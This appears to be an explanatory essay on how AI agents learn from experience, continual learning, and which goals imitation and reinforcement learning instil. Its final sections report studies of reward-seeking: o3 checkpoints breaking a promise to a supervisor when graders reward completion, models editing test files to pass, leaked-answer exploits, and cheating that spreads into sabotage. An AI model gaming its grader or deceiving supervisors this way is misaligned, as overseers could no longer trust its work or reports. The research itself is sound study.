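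A model can learn from the results of its actions even when no reward is available. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang and colleagues start with expert demonstrations. They have the model try several other actions at each state the expert visited, and they record what happens next, such as an error message after the model enters an impossible date.

The researchers used these records in two ways. In implicit world modelling, the model first learns to predict what followed each action, then imitates the expert as usual. If $s_i$ is a state the expert visited, $a_i^j$ is one of the model's alternatives and $s_i^j$ is the state that followed, the loss for the first stage is

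$$-\sum_{i,j}\log p_\theta(s_i^j\mid s_i,a_i^j)$$

The model is trained with ordinary next-token prediction on text that describes the consequences of its own actions. In the household environment, 21,031 recorded steps produced 189,279 training examples, because the model tried eight alternatives to each expert action.

In self-reflection, the model compares the results and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. In a shopping task, for example, it might explain that a $30 shirt exceeds the customer's $20 limit. The model then learns to produce both the explanation and the expert's action. Neither method uses a reward.

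Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in eight environments. Both methods beat imitation every time with the same number of training steps, by between 0.6 and 18.4 percentage points. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Environment | Imitation | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (laboratory experiments) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
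| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (software tools) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (questions that need several searches) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (varied websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The numbers are success rates in per cent, except for SearchQA, where they measure how closely the words of the answer match those of the correct answer. Self-reflection helped most with planning under several constraints, while world modelling did well where the environment responded predictably. With either method, the model still failed more than nine in ten tasks on WebArena-Lite.

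Both methods also needed fewer demonstrations. Early experience beat imitation trained on all the demonstrations while using an eighth of them on WebShop and half of them in the household environment.

The gains seem to depend on observing real consequences. When the model explained the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, and then learned from those explanations, its success on WebShop fell to 25.0%, well below plain imitation. Using DPO to train the model to prefer the expert's actions to its own raised the score to 53.1% at best, but training soon collapsed.

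Reinforcement learning also produced better results when it followed early experience instead of imitation. With GRPO, the same 8-billion-parameter model reached 80.5% on WebShop after imitation, 91.4% after world modelling and 89.8% after self-reflection. In the household environment, it reached 93.8% after imitation, 97.7% after world modelling and 98.5% after self-reflection.

Without any of this preparation, the model's success rate on WebShop started at 0%, and GRPO raised it only to 0.8%. But a Qwen model that started at 0.8% reached 64.8%, so a very low starting rate doesn't always prevent learning.

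Early experience doesn't require a reward, but it still requires a safe place to experiment. To compare several actions in the same state, the model has to return to that state each time, which is hard on a live airline site. Self-reflection also assumes that the expert's choice was better than the alternatives. Zhang and colleagues found that it worked best with two to four alternatives, partly because larger sets sometimes included other actions that would have led to success, and the model then had to explain why a good action was wrong.

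### A full pipeline

The largest K2-Horizon model has 375 billion parameters. It first learned to predict 15.1 trillion tokens of text, then another 1.9 trillion in a stage called mid-training, which prepared it for much longer inputs. From the start of mid-training, the developers mixed example agent sessions into the data, including 1.84 million research conversations in which an agent searches documents and writes up what it finds.

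Poor examples harmed the model. In early versions of the data, some sessions used tools that their instructions had not listed, and the model trained on this data often invented tool calls. One session repeated the same useless command 819 times and still passed every check used at the time.

Next came reinforcement learning on five separate copies of the model, for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. Each batch contained 1,024 or 2,048 attempts. Despite the research on step-level credit, the developers gave each attempt a single advantage, as in ordinary GRPO. They made between 8 and 128 attempts at each task, and as the 50-step example shows, large groups partly make up for coarse credit. The table shows the effect on the three copies that worked as agents, both on their training tasks and on separate tests:

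| Copy | Average reward in training | Separate test |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 69.3% to 80.3% | GDPval: 45.2% to 58.7% |
| Tool use | 47.3% to 53.0% | τ³-Banking: 11.0% to 24.0% |
| Search | 55.4% to 61.8% | BrowseComp: 59.2% to 62.5% |

The reward for search leaves out attempts that became too long. When those attempts are counted as failures, the reward barely changed, from 47.6% to 47.9%. For office work, training raised the score by 21 points, but that score also included penalties for badly formed tool calls. About half of the gain came from avoiding penalties rather than doing the work better.

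The office-work copy became more reliable and solved a few more tasks. Its pass@1 rose from 73.3% to 89.3%, and its pass@32 rose from 90.7% to 98.1%.

The developers then merged the weights of the five copies, which took a few minutes, and fine-tuned the result on 330 billion tokens of example sessions. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the model scored 37.8% after mid-training, 46.1% after reinforcement learning and merging, and 70.2% after fine-tuning. According to an audit, 24 of the final model's 500 successful attempts exploited leaked answers or flaws in the tests. Counting those as failures lowers the final score to 66.9%.

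Imitation added about three times as many points as reinforcement learning on this test. The comparison favors imitation, because its fine-tuning examples used the same command-line interface as the test, while reinforcement learning included no tasks of this kind. Fine-tuning also took longer, 8.6 days compared with 4.7.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations made waiting the model's usual response when the terminal seemed stuck. Reinforcement learning had made waiting more common, but the model still sent repeated interrupt commands in 11.6% of attempts, compared with 12.9% after mid-training and fewer than 1% after fine-tuning. The relevant mid-training data contained 446 turns that followed unchanged output, and the agent didn't simply wait in any of them. In the fine-tuning examples, it waited 70% of the time.

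Two medium-sized models in the family were trained without reinforcement learning. After mid-training and fine-tuning, they scored 62.6% and 58.6% on Terminal-Bench. So imitation alone can produce a capable agent if the examples are good enough, though most of the fine-tuning examples came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, which had been trained with reinforcement learning.

### Practice on real robots

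A robot can't practise thousands of times faster than real life, and someone has to reset the task between attempts, for example by unfolding the laundry. Even so, the company Physical Intelligence showed in November 2025 that practice could improve a robot policy built on human demonstrations. Its model, π*0.6, produces movements from camera images and an instruction. The tasks included folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso.

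The robots attempted each task, people recorded whether they succeeded, and operators sometimes took over to correct a mistake. A value function learned to predict how far each situation was from success. The company used these predictions to label each recorded action as better or worse than expected, then trained the policy to imitate each action given its label. In use, the policy receives the "better" label. This resembles return conditioning, but the label describes the action's advantage instead of the whole attempt's result, so a good movement can count as good even if the attempt later fails.

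On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. This is online reinforcement learning because the company collected new attempts and trained on them, even though the robots' weights stayed fixed during each attempt. The operators' corrections were also new demonstrations, so some of the improvement may have come from further imitation.

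## Does an agent have to keep learning while it is in use?

Physical Intelligence's robots improved because the company collected their attempts and trained the policy again. Between rounds of training, a robot that jams a box one day will probably jam it again the next unless something in the system changes. An agent can improve without changing its weights by keeping notes on what went wrong. In the experiments so far, notes provide much of the benefit of experience. Changing the weights adds to this, and it may be essential for an agent that has to master a whole new field.

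The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) separates when a system learns from where it stores the result, and definitions of continual learning vary on both points. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, counts as learning any change to the weights, to information stored outside them, or to both. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) sets a stricter standard. The agent must update itself throughout one uninterrupted lifetime, without being told when one task ends and another begins. That excludes practice on websites that developers reset after every attempt.

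### The argument from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make the best-known case that agents must learn mainly from what they do. David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human data can't take AI much further. Developers have used, or will soon use, most of the data that could improve a strong agent, and no existing text contains discoveries that people have yet to make.
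2. Any fixed method of producing synthetic data will also fall behind as the agent improves, whereas data from the agent's own interactions can keep pace.
3. Ratings cap performance if people give them before seeing the consequences, because the agent can't discover a strategy that its raters undervalue.
4. Strong agents therefore need long streams of experience, direct ways to observe and act on the world, rewards that measure what happened there, and plans that draw on this experience.

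Their main example of a system going beyond human data is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that achieved a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning, with another program checking each proof. AlphaProof did most of this practice before the competition, so it is mainly evidence for online reinforcement learning during training. DeepMind also let it train on variations of the contest problems while it was trying to solve them, which is a form of learning while in use. But few other tasks have anything like a proof checker, which can supply a reliable reward at any moment.

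A shortage of human text wouldn't end imitation, because models can also imitate other models, as K2-Horizon did. The models it imitated had trained with reinforcement learning, so it still depended on experience, though not its own. A model may also be able to derive a new discovery from existing records, even though they don't contain it. Language models have already solved open mathematical problems, and we have no sign that their weights changed while they worked.

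Silver and Sutton's point about ratings is sound, but they overstate it by calling the result an "impenetrable ceiling". Raters can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written, so the agent is limited by what they can recognise. A rater who has never heard of a small airport near Lisbon might mark down an itinerary that uses it, even if the traveller would arrive two hours earlier.

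Rewards based on measured results avoid this problem. Silver and Sutton contrast an expert who judges a cake recipe with a person who eats the cake and reports how it tasted. Both are human judgements, but only the second measures a result. Optimising such measurements has its own dangers, which belong under the question of what goals an agent has after training.

Developers can measure many results during training, for example by checking the airline's database on a practice website. A health assistant is harder, because no simulator can show whether a particular person will sleep better after six months of advice, so the data have to come from real use. But a company could collect six months of results from a thousand users and train the next version on them, so that the product learns from use even if no individual assistant changes its weights.

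The part of the argument most relevant to deployment is long streams of experience. The health assistant can't predict how one user's sleep will respond to late coffee, so it has to carry information from one week to the next. However, Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that adaptation can happen by any means, including within the context, so by their definition an assistant that consults a diary of the user's sleep is learning.

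They also argue that an agent must test inherited ideas against reality. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem through spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might use Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making predictions and observing what happened. But a model with fixed weights can also run experiments and read the results, as the agent that keeps written rules about business software already does. It is less clear whether such an agent could build a new science from its results.

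The paper makes a strong case for using online reinforcement learning in training and for letting deployed agents retain information. It gives much less support to the claim that deployed agents' weights have to change.

### Sutton's case for lifelong learning

In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast interview with the two founders of a new company, Oak Lab, Sutton sets a stricter standard than in his paper with Silver. He says that "all learning is continual," so "continual learning" should not need its own term. In his view, a mind needs both a goal, which he thinks language models lack, and the ability to keep learning, so a system that stops learning when people start to use it is incomplete. When the interviewer points out that assistants save memories and learn within a conversation, Sutton answers that their weights never change.

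Sutton and Javed's main argument is based on the big world hypothesis, which is that the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents. Any agent must therefore rely on rough approximations. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in, so the agent has to keep adjusting its approximation as it moves around.

For the same reason, Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake", since a program that generates it describes a much smaller world than the real one. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. A company would need experts who understood the problem to make useful synthetic data for the drone, but it would not need them if the drone learned from its own flights.

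The interviewer objected that several self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and get good results. Javed replied that engineers had to keep finding and correcting differences between the simulator and real roads, and that an agent should do this itself. This is a good argument, because the engineers' work is expensive and doesn't cover problems nobody has simulated yet. But it also implies that training in simulation can work when a company is willing to pay for the corrections.

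The big world hypothesis shows that a fixed model will be wrong about something, but not how much has to change to correct the error. Suppose the flight assistant has learned to use 500 airline websites, and a customer wants to fly with an airline it has never seen. A page of notes may be enough for it to learn one more site, whereas learning to investigate accidents would take far more.

Sutton expects people to copy an experienced agent and let each copy keep learning. He doesn't want every agent to start from nothing, and copying lets an agent begin with prior knowledge and still learn while in use.

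Oak Lab aims to build intelligence from experience instead of large datasets, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, the AI company of the video-game programmer John Carmack, to start the lab. Their target is an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own AI*. Sequoia Capital says the founders also want it to have a trillion parameters and to stay coherent as it learns. They have a long way to go, since Sutton himself calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*.

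The company shares its name with a design that Sutton presented in a talk, NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*. Every part of the design keeps learning, and each weight has its own step size, which the system also learns. The agent builds more abstract knowledge in five steps, which we can illustrate with the flight assistant:

1. It constructs a feature, such as "the fare calendar is open".
2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature true.
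3. It learns an option, a way of acting that achieves the subtask.
4. It learns a model of what happens when it uses the option.
5. It plans with the model, treating "open the calendar" as a single move.

The agent would choose these subtasks itself, whereas in today's training environments developers or other language models write the tasks.

### Can a frozen network imitate a learner?

Byrnes argued in March 2026 that even a model that imitates people well can't imitate the way they learn, at least over long periods. Suppose a network learns the video game Breakout by reinforcement learning, starting with random moves and changing its weights over a million updates. A transformer watches and learns to predict each move. If we then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play, Byrnes argues that it won't find better strategies over the next 10 million moves, although the original network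 might.

The original network learned by changing its weights. The transformer can't change its own weights while in use, so its activations (the temporary numbers it computes while reading) would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes. An ideal predictor that could consider every possible program would find the original's learning algorithm and run it. A transformer can only do calculations that fit within its layers, and training another large network inside them would take far too much computation.

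Byrnes thinks the same applies to imitating people. In his view, a language model can imitate someone as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying a subject covered in the model's training text, but it can't imitate the process of learning well enough to reproduce years of work in a field that doesn't exist yet. He accepts that activations can imitate a few steps of weight updates, so the dispute is about how much learning they can imitate.

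One reply is that a model isn't limited to a single pass through its layers, because each token it writes becomes input for the next pass. A model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore perform up to 60,000 steps in sequence. It could work out a new concept, write a clear explanation, and build on it later. However, results from the last layer can return to the first only through the chosen token, which carries at most about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens.

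Byrnes answers that notes are just more text, which the unchanged network has to understand from scratch on every pass. A model could be trained on data with all linear algebra removed, then given a textbook on the subject in its context. To understand eigenvectors, it would first have to understand matrices and how to multiply them. Nobody has run this experiment, but Byrnes predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the book. A person could solve them after weeks of study, because studying changes the brain.

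Reinforcement learning might overcome part of the difficulty. It could reward a model for writing explanations that it can later use, and for trying a different explanation when one fails. Longer practice tasks also give the model more to learn within each attempt, so training on them should favour this skill more strongly. Cook and colleagues already do something similar on a small scale by rewarding a model for using a teacher's feedback to solve a problem before the conversation ends. Byrnes, however, doubts that any such training could replace millions of weight updates.

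There is little direct evidence. One reader of Byrnes's argument trained a small recurrent network to imitate a simple learner that chooses among slot machines. The training examples lasted 50 steps, but the network continued to learn until step 100. This shows that imitation can teach some learning rules, but a slot-machine learner only has to remember how often it tried each machine and how well each one paid, which is far less than a large network stores.

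Other researchers have trained transformers on the histories of reinforcement learners and reported that the transformers learn new tasks in context. Byrnes objects that the transformer may have learned the good strategies from the later part of each history. Someone who watches a friend beat a difficult opponent can win quickly by copying the friend, without having become better at learning. Byrnes suggests a fairer test, in which the recorded histories end well before the reinforcement learner has finished improving and the transformer is checked to see if it performs better than anything in those histories.

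Developers could also change the weights with less computation. Sakana AI has trained networks that turn a document directly into a small set of weight changes for a language model. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in the weights may be closer than most people assume. Even if that is true, it would not refute Byrnes, who says that such learning would come from the code that updates the weights, not from imitation.

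The argument is persuasive for an agent that has to build a large body of new concepts on its own, but it has little bearing on one that has to remember where an airline has moved its baggage page. Even where it applies, the weights don't have to change during a task, since developers could train the next version on what the agent learned.

### From notes to weights

Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, tested a loop of this kind. A model plays a game and reads the records of its attempts one by one, adding general lessons to a growing set of notes. It then trains to act without the notes as a frozen copy of itself acts with them. If $x$ is the game so far, $e$ the notes and $y$ the model's response, training minimises

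$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,e,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\Big\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid e,x,y_{<t})\Big)\right]$$

where the teacher is the frozen copy. This is a form of self-distillation. It needs no numerical reward, although the game does report in words when the player falls into a hole or reaches the goal. It also doesn't need access to the game during training, because the model only writes its next response to situations already on record. A company could therefore use it without being able to enter its customers' systems.

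The researchers used two small puzzles and removed the rules from the instructions. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a 3-by-3 grid that contains two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target on a 6-by-6 grid. They measured success on 128 new maps:

| Game and model | Experience used | No experience | In the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Raw records of play | 7.5% | 10.9% | 7.8% |
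| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Notes | 7.5% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | Notes by the larger Qwen3-4B | 7.3% | 18.0% | 22.7% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | Its own notes | 7.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |

With notes in the prompt and no change to its weights, the model achieved about three quarters of the total gain in Sokoban and, with its own notes, about 70% in Frozen Lake. Training on the notes added the rest. Raw records helped much less than notes, so working out the lessons mattered more than keeping the history. The smaller model also did better with its own notes than with a larger model's, perhaps because the larger model recommended strategies that the smaller one couldn't carry out.

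As the notes grew, their benefit levelled off. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the prompt filling up. However, they capped the notes at 2,048 or 8,192 tokens, and a higher cap might have delayed the levelling off. Training moved the lessons into the model's weights, which left room for new notes. Further rounds of play and training raised success again, and by the third round the Frozen Lake model's responses were about 30% shorter.

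The model's ability to follow other instructions stayed close to its original level when it trained on its own responses, but declined when it imitated responses written by the copy that had the notes. This fits the evidence that models forget less when they are trained on their own responses.

The games are very simple, and a developer could have written the missing rules into the prompt. The experiment shows that the loop can work over a few rounds, but not that it could accumulate years of expertise.

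### Different changes call for different updates

Games with fixed rules can't show what happens when the world itself changes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on four kinds of change. All the methods started with Qwen3-8B, without written reasoning, except in one part of the agent test. The methods that matter most here are:

- GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the prompt and keeps the versions that score best.
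- ACE, which edits a written playbook by adding, keeping or deleting entries.
- SDFT, which fine-tunes the model while using its previous version as a teacher.
- GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that compares attempts in groups.

| What changed | Test | Best result | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Tool use, then financial questions, then biology | SDFT finished at or above its starting score on all three | GEPA lost almost all its gain in finance during the biology stage |
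| Particular facts | Edits to Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 | GEPA scored highest on changed facts, at 0.24 out of 1 | SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
| A slow trend | Whether a share price would rise in the 30 days after an annual report, 2015 to 2020 | SDFT reached about 62% on later years | GRPO, GEPA and ACE got worse on later years |
| The agent's own workspace | Linked tasks in Gmail | ACE and ordinary fine-tuning both improved success at every length | Success was close to zero on chains of ten tasks |

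SDFT stays close to its previous version, which helped it accumulate skills but made it slow to replace outdated facts. GEPA learned new facts quickly by writing them into the prompt, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. It had no examples of the unchanged facts while rewriting the prompt, so nothing discouraged edits that lowered that score. GRPO learned less than GEPA, averaging 1.6 points above the starting model on changed facts, but it did not lose old facts as it learned new ones.

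In the share-price experiment, the starting model was right about half the time. Few later years remained for testing as training went on, so the 62% figure could partly reflect how the market moved in those years.

The Gmail test is closest to the flight assistant's work. The agent might create a label, rename it, and then apply it to an email under its new name. A playbook from earlier attempts raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-task chains from 32.4% to 46.5% without changing its weights. The 8-billion-parameter model couldn't complete any chain of more than one task at first. After fine-tuning, it completed 40.0% of three-task chains, 20.0% of five-task chains and 6.7% of ten-task chains. But it learned from a stronger agent's successes, so its improvement is better evidence for imitation than for learning from its own experience in use.

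*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that prompts alone are not enough in most of these settings. That is fair for GEPA and ACE, which put one evolving document in front of every question. But it doesn't cover an agent that looks up the current Wikipedia page or searches a large store of notes, because none of the eight methods does this. Looking facts up is the obvious alternative to learning them when they change every month, and the flight assistant should look up today's fares rather than try to memorise them.

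### Products that learn from their users

Companies usually keep a model's weights fixed after release, though outsiders know little about how often companies update the models people use, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026).

Cursor Tab, which learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions, is the clearest exception. Its circumstances are unusually favourable because a two-hour round of updates covers about 33 million requests, users respond to each suggestion almost at once, and a bad suggestion distracts them only briefly. Radical Ventures, an investor in the AI company Writer, says that Writer's "self-evolving" models periodically update their weights with recent insights, but an investor's description is weak evidence of how well this works.

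Many other products learn more slowly, if we count successive versions as one system. Users' ratings and complaints can influence how developers train the next version. Javed would object that people still control this process. He asks what would happen to the synthetic data if all the engineers at the leading companies went on vacation. Cursor's loop also depends on engineers to build and maintain it, but its users make the judgements that guide each update.

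The flight assistant would get far fewer judgements, and get them late. A customer may discover a tight connection only on the day of travel, and the company can't buy people bad tickets to see what happens. If an airline moves a button, the assistant can write that down and use it for the next customer. But to learn which connections are too tight, it may need the results of thousands of trips. By then, the company could train a new version on those results and test it before release.

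## Which goals do imitation and reinforcement learning leave a model with?

A company that retrains the flight assistant on the results of thousands of trips has to decide which results to reward. It could reward low fares, few complaints or repeat business, and each choice might produce a different assistant. Imitation tends to pass on the aims, habits and faults of whoever produced the examples, while reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, even if nobody wanted it. With either method, a model that behaves perfectly in training could have any of several goals, including satisfying the grader (the program or model that scores its attempts).

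### What imitation passes on

Byrnes thinks imitation explains most of what language models can do and much of their good conduct. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes points out that pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. A network that learns to expect the letter "a" in some context will write "a" there. By contrast, a person who sees a stranger queuing for ice cream learns what the stranger wants, but doesn't join the queue without a reason of their own.

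A base model reproduces the kindness and rule-following common in human text without needing such a reason. Byrnes therefore takes a language model's friendliness as some evidence that it isn't hiding indifference to people. He would not draw the same conclusion about an agent that had learned mainly from reward.

Imitation passes on faults in the same way. If the travel agents in the flight records steered clients towards an airline that paid them commission, a model that imitates them exactly will also steer clients towards that airline, even though it receives no commission.

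Imitation doesn't guarantee human aims either, because developers choose the examples. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please OpenAI's leadership, and one to please an automatic grader. On short programming tasks, each version sided with the party it had learned to please, though the user-pleasing version did so less reliably. On three other sets of tasks, that version leaned slightly towards the grader. Imitation can therefore teach a model to please its grader, and a model that imitates one trained by reinforcement learning may pick up such habits.

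### Three goals that can earn the same reward

Suppose the flight assistant practises on a cloned website and earns 1 when the database contains the right booking. In every practice task, the right flight happens to be the cheapest. At least three goals would then earn full marks, and they would lead to different choices later:

| What the assistant aims at | Practice tasks | A customer wants a dearer direct flight | The check looks only at the date |
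|---|---|---|---|
| The booking the customer wants | Right flight | Direct flight | Right flight |
| The cheapest flight | Right flight | Cheapest flight | Cheapest flight |
| Passing the check | Right flight | Direct flight, if the check requires it | Any flight on that date |

A well-known experiment, summarised by Højmark and colleagues in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, produced the kind of goal in the middle row. An agent in a video game earned reward for collecting a coin that always stood at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. The reward was correct, but the agent learned a goal that was merely correlated with it. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

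We can calculate how fast such a trait spreads. Let $z$ be 1 if an attempt uses the biggest airline and 0 otherwise. For one exact round of imitating successes, the formula for success conditioning gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_+}[z]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[z]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(z,Q)}{V}$$

where $Q$ is the success rate of each choice, $V$ is the average success rate, and the covariance is positive if the trait is more common among choices that succeed. Suppose half of all attempts use the biggest airline. Its website is simple, so 60% of those attempts succeed, compared with 40% on other sites. The covariance is 0.05 and $V$ is 0.5, so the airline's share rises from 50% to 60% in one round. After five rounds it is 88%, although no customer asked for that airline and the reward never mentions it.

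Biologists use the same relation, part of the Price equation, to describe how traits spread by natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning. In one test, a small policy learned with GRPO from a reward that depended only on the quality of its actions. The actions also had a second trait, which became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and rarer when it was negatively correlated.

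### Does reward itself become the goal?

In the policy gradient, reward multiplies an update to the weights and need not be an input to the model. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we therefore shouldn't assume a trained agent has reward as its goal. Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward follows decisions about rubbish, so training strengthens the robot's tendency to notice rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin.

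If the robot later works out what the button does, it still has no obvious motive to press it. Pressing the button would train the robot to press buttons, and it might then leave the rubbish on the floor, which a robot that aims at clean floors would avoid.

One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for everything that reliably accompanies reward, such as reaching the bin. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet people don't care about that above all else. Turner accepts that an agent might come to value reward to some degree, but doesn't expect it to be the agent's main motive.

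This argument depends on what the agent was considering when it received the reward. The robot starts with no knowledge of reward, but a language model has learned about graders and unit tests from its training text before its first attempt. If its reasoning includes a guess about what the grader will check, and the guess raises its score, training strengthens that kind of reasoning too.

Turner's essay did not examine the effect of pretraining. Turner has since accepted that pretraining makes reward-seeking more likely, but still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce a model whose main goal is the reward signal itself.

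A model might also please its grader as a means to something else, for example to avoid retraining that would change its other goals. It would then have no reason to keep pleasing graders once they could no longer affect it. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* judges that current models mostly please graders without an ulterior motive. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motives are at least as plausible as wanting a high reward on the current attempt, and that their risks differ.

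### Later versions of o3 sided more with the grader

A model that serves its developer and one that serves its grader behave identically when both parties want the same thing. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the two. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks, according to which graders reward one coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. A second copy learned the reverse. If $G$ is the grader, $D$ the opposing party and $f$ a style such as using single quotation marks, the measure is

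$$\text{gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

The first term is how often the model uses style $f$ when it believes that the grader wants $f$ and the other party doesn't. The second is how often it uses $f$ when it believes that the other party wants $f$ and the grader doesn't. A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preference over the other party's.

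The documents described only what each party wanted and never showed a model acting on it, so the copies had no such behaviour to imitate. The researchers avoided putting the claims in a prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or realise it was being tested.

They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version, covering three coding styles and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law.

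Later versions sided more with the grader on average across 14 sets of programming tasks. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main task sets and mixed on the other two.

The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one programming task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish the work without it. The table shows how often two versions broke the promise. In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

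| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it learned from any documents. The documents therefore had their largest effect when they said that the grader rewarded honesty, which made the model far more honest. But honesty that depends on this belief may disappear when the model expects no grader, or one that checks only the result. The same pattern appeared in a test that pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

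This is good evidence that reward-seeking increased in that run. The researchers tested several other explanations, including that later versions had absorbed the documents better, and none adequately accounted for the change. However, they studied one run of one model family, mostly on short tasks, and the versions had no safety training, so we can't infer from the results how the released o3 would behave.

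The results don't refute Turner either. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader change its behaviour. Turner's "reward optimizer" has to meet a higher standard. It must reliably choose reward over finishing the task when it can't have both. In one transcript that comes close, a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. The researchers selected this example, so it doesn't show how often the model makes such choices.

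### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A trick that works in one training environment may be useless in the next, but working out what the grader checks can help in nearly all of them. In an invented example, each round of training multiplies the odds of any strategy that works by 1.5. A trick specific to one environment starts with odds of 1 to 10, and reasoning about the grader starts at 1 to 1,000.

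After 20 rounds in a single environment, the odds of the trick and of reasoning about the grader have grown by the same factor, so the trick is still 100 times as likely. If the 20 rounds instead cover 20 environments, each with its own trick, each trick gets only one round and reaches odds of 0.15. Reasoning about the grader gets all 20 and reaches odds of about 3.3, which makes it 22 times as likely as any single trick. This assumes that what the model learns about graders in one environment carries over fully to the others.

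*Physics of RL* studies this effect in a mathematical toy model. Reward-seeking can start out very unlikely and still dominate after training if the environments are varied enough. The boundary beyond which it dominates is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot of variety against starting probability, so multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor can offset each tenfold drop in the starting probability.

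Doing what the user asks also works across environments. Turner similarly noted in 2022 that a broad range of tasks might strengthen reasoning about reward but would select equally for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. The two strategies score differently only when a grader rewards something the user didn't want, and then reward-seeking scores higher. The effect of variety should therefore depend on how many of the graders are flawed.

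### Exploiting flawed tests

Programming tasks often have flawed graders because tests cover only part of what a program should do. Redwood Research trained two open models on coding tasks and rewarded any solution that passed the tests. Both models learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problem.

Højmark and colleagues found that, for one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour had risen from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents didn't mention editing tests, so gpt-oss-120b had apparently learned something broader than one trick. A model can also cheat out of narrow habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests, without considering the grader.

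A model that learns to cheat in training can also start to misbehave in other ways. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat, then trained it in some of the company's real coding environments. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* reports that when the model learned to cheat, it also began to consider malicious goals, cooperate with bad actors and sabotage research. When the researchers presented cheating as acceptable during training, the model still learned to cheat but did not develop the other bad behaviour.

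Andreas's account of prediction suggests a reason. In ordinary text, a person who cheats is more likely to behave badly elsewhere, but a person who takes a permitted shortcut is not.

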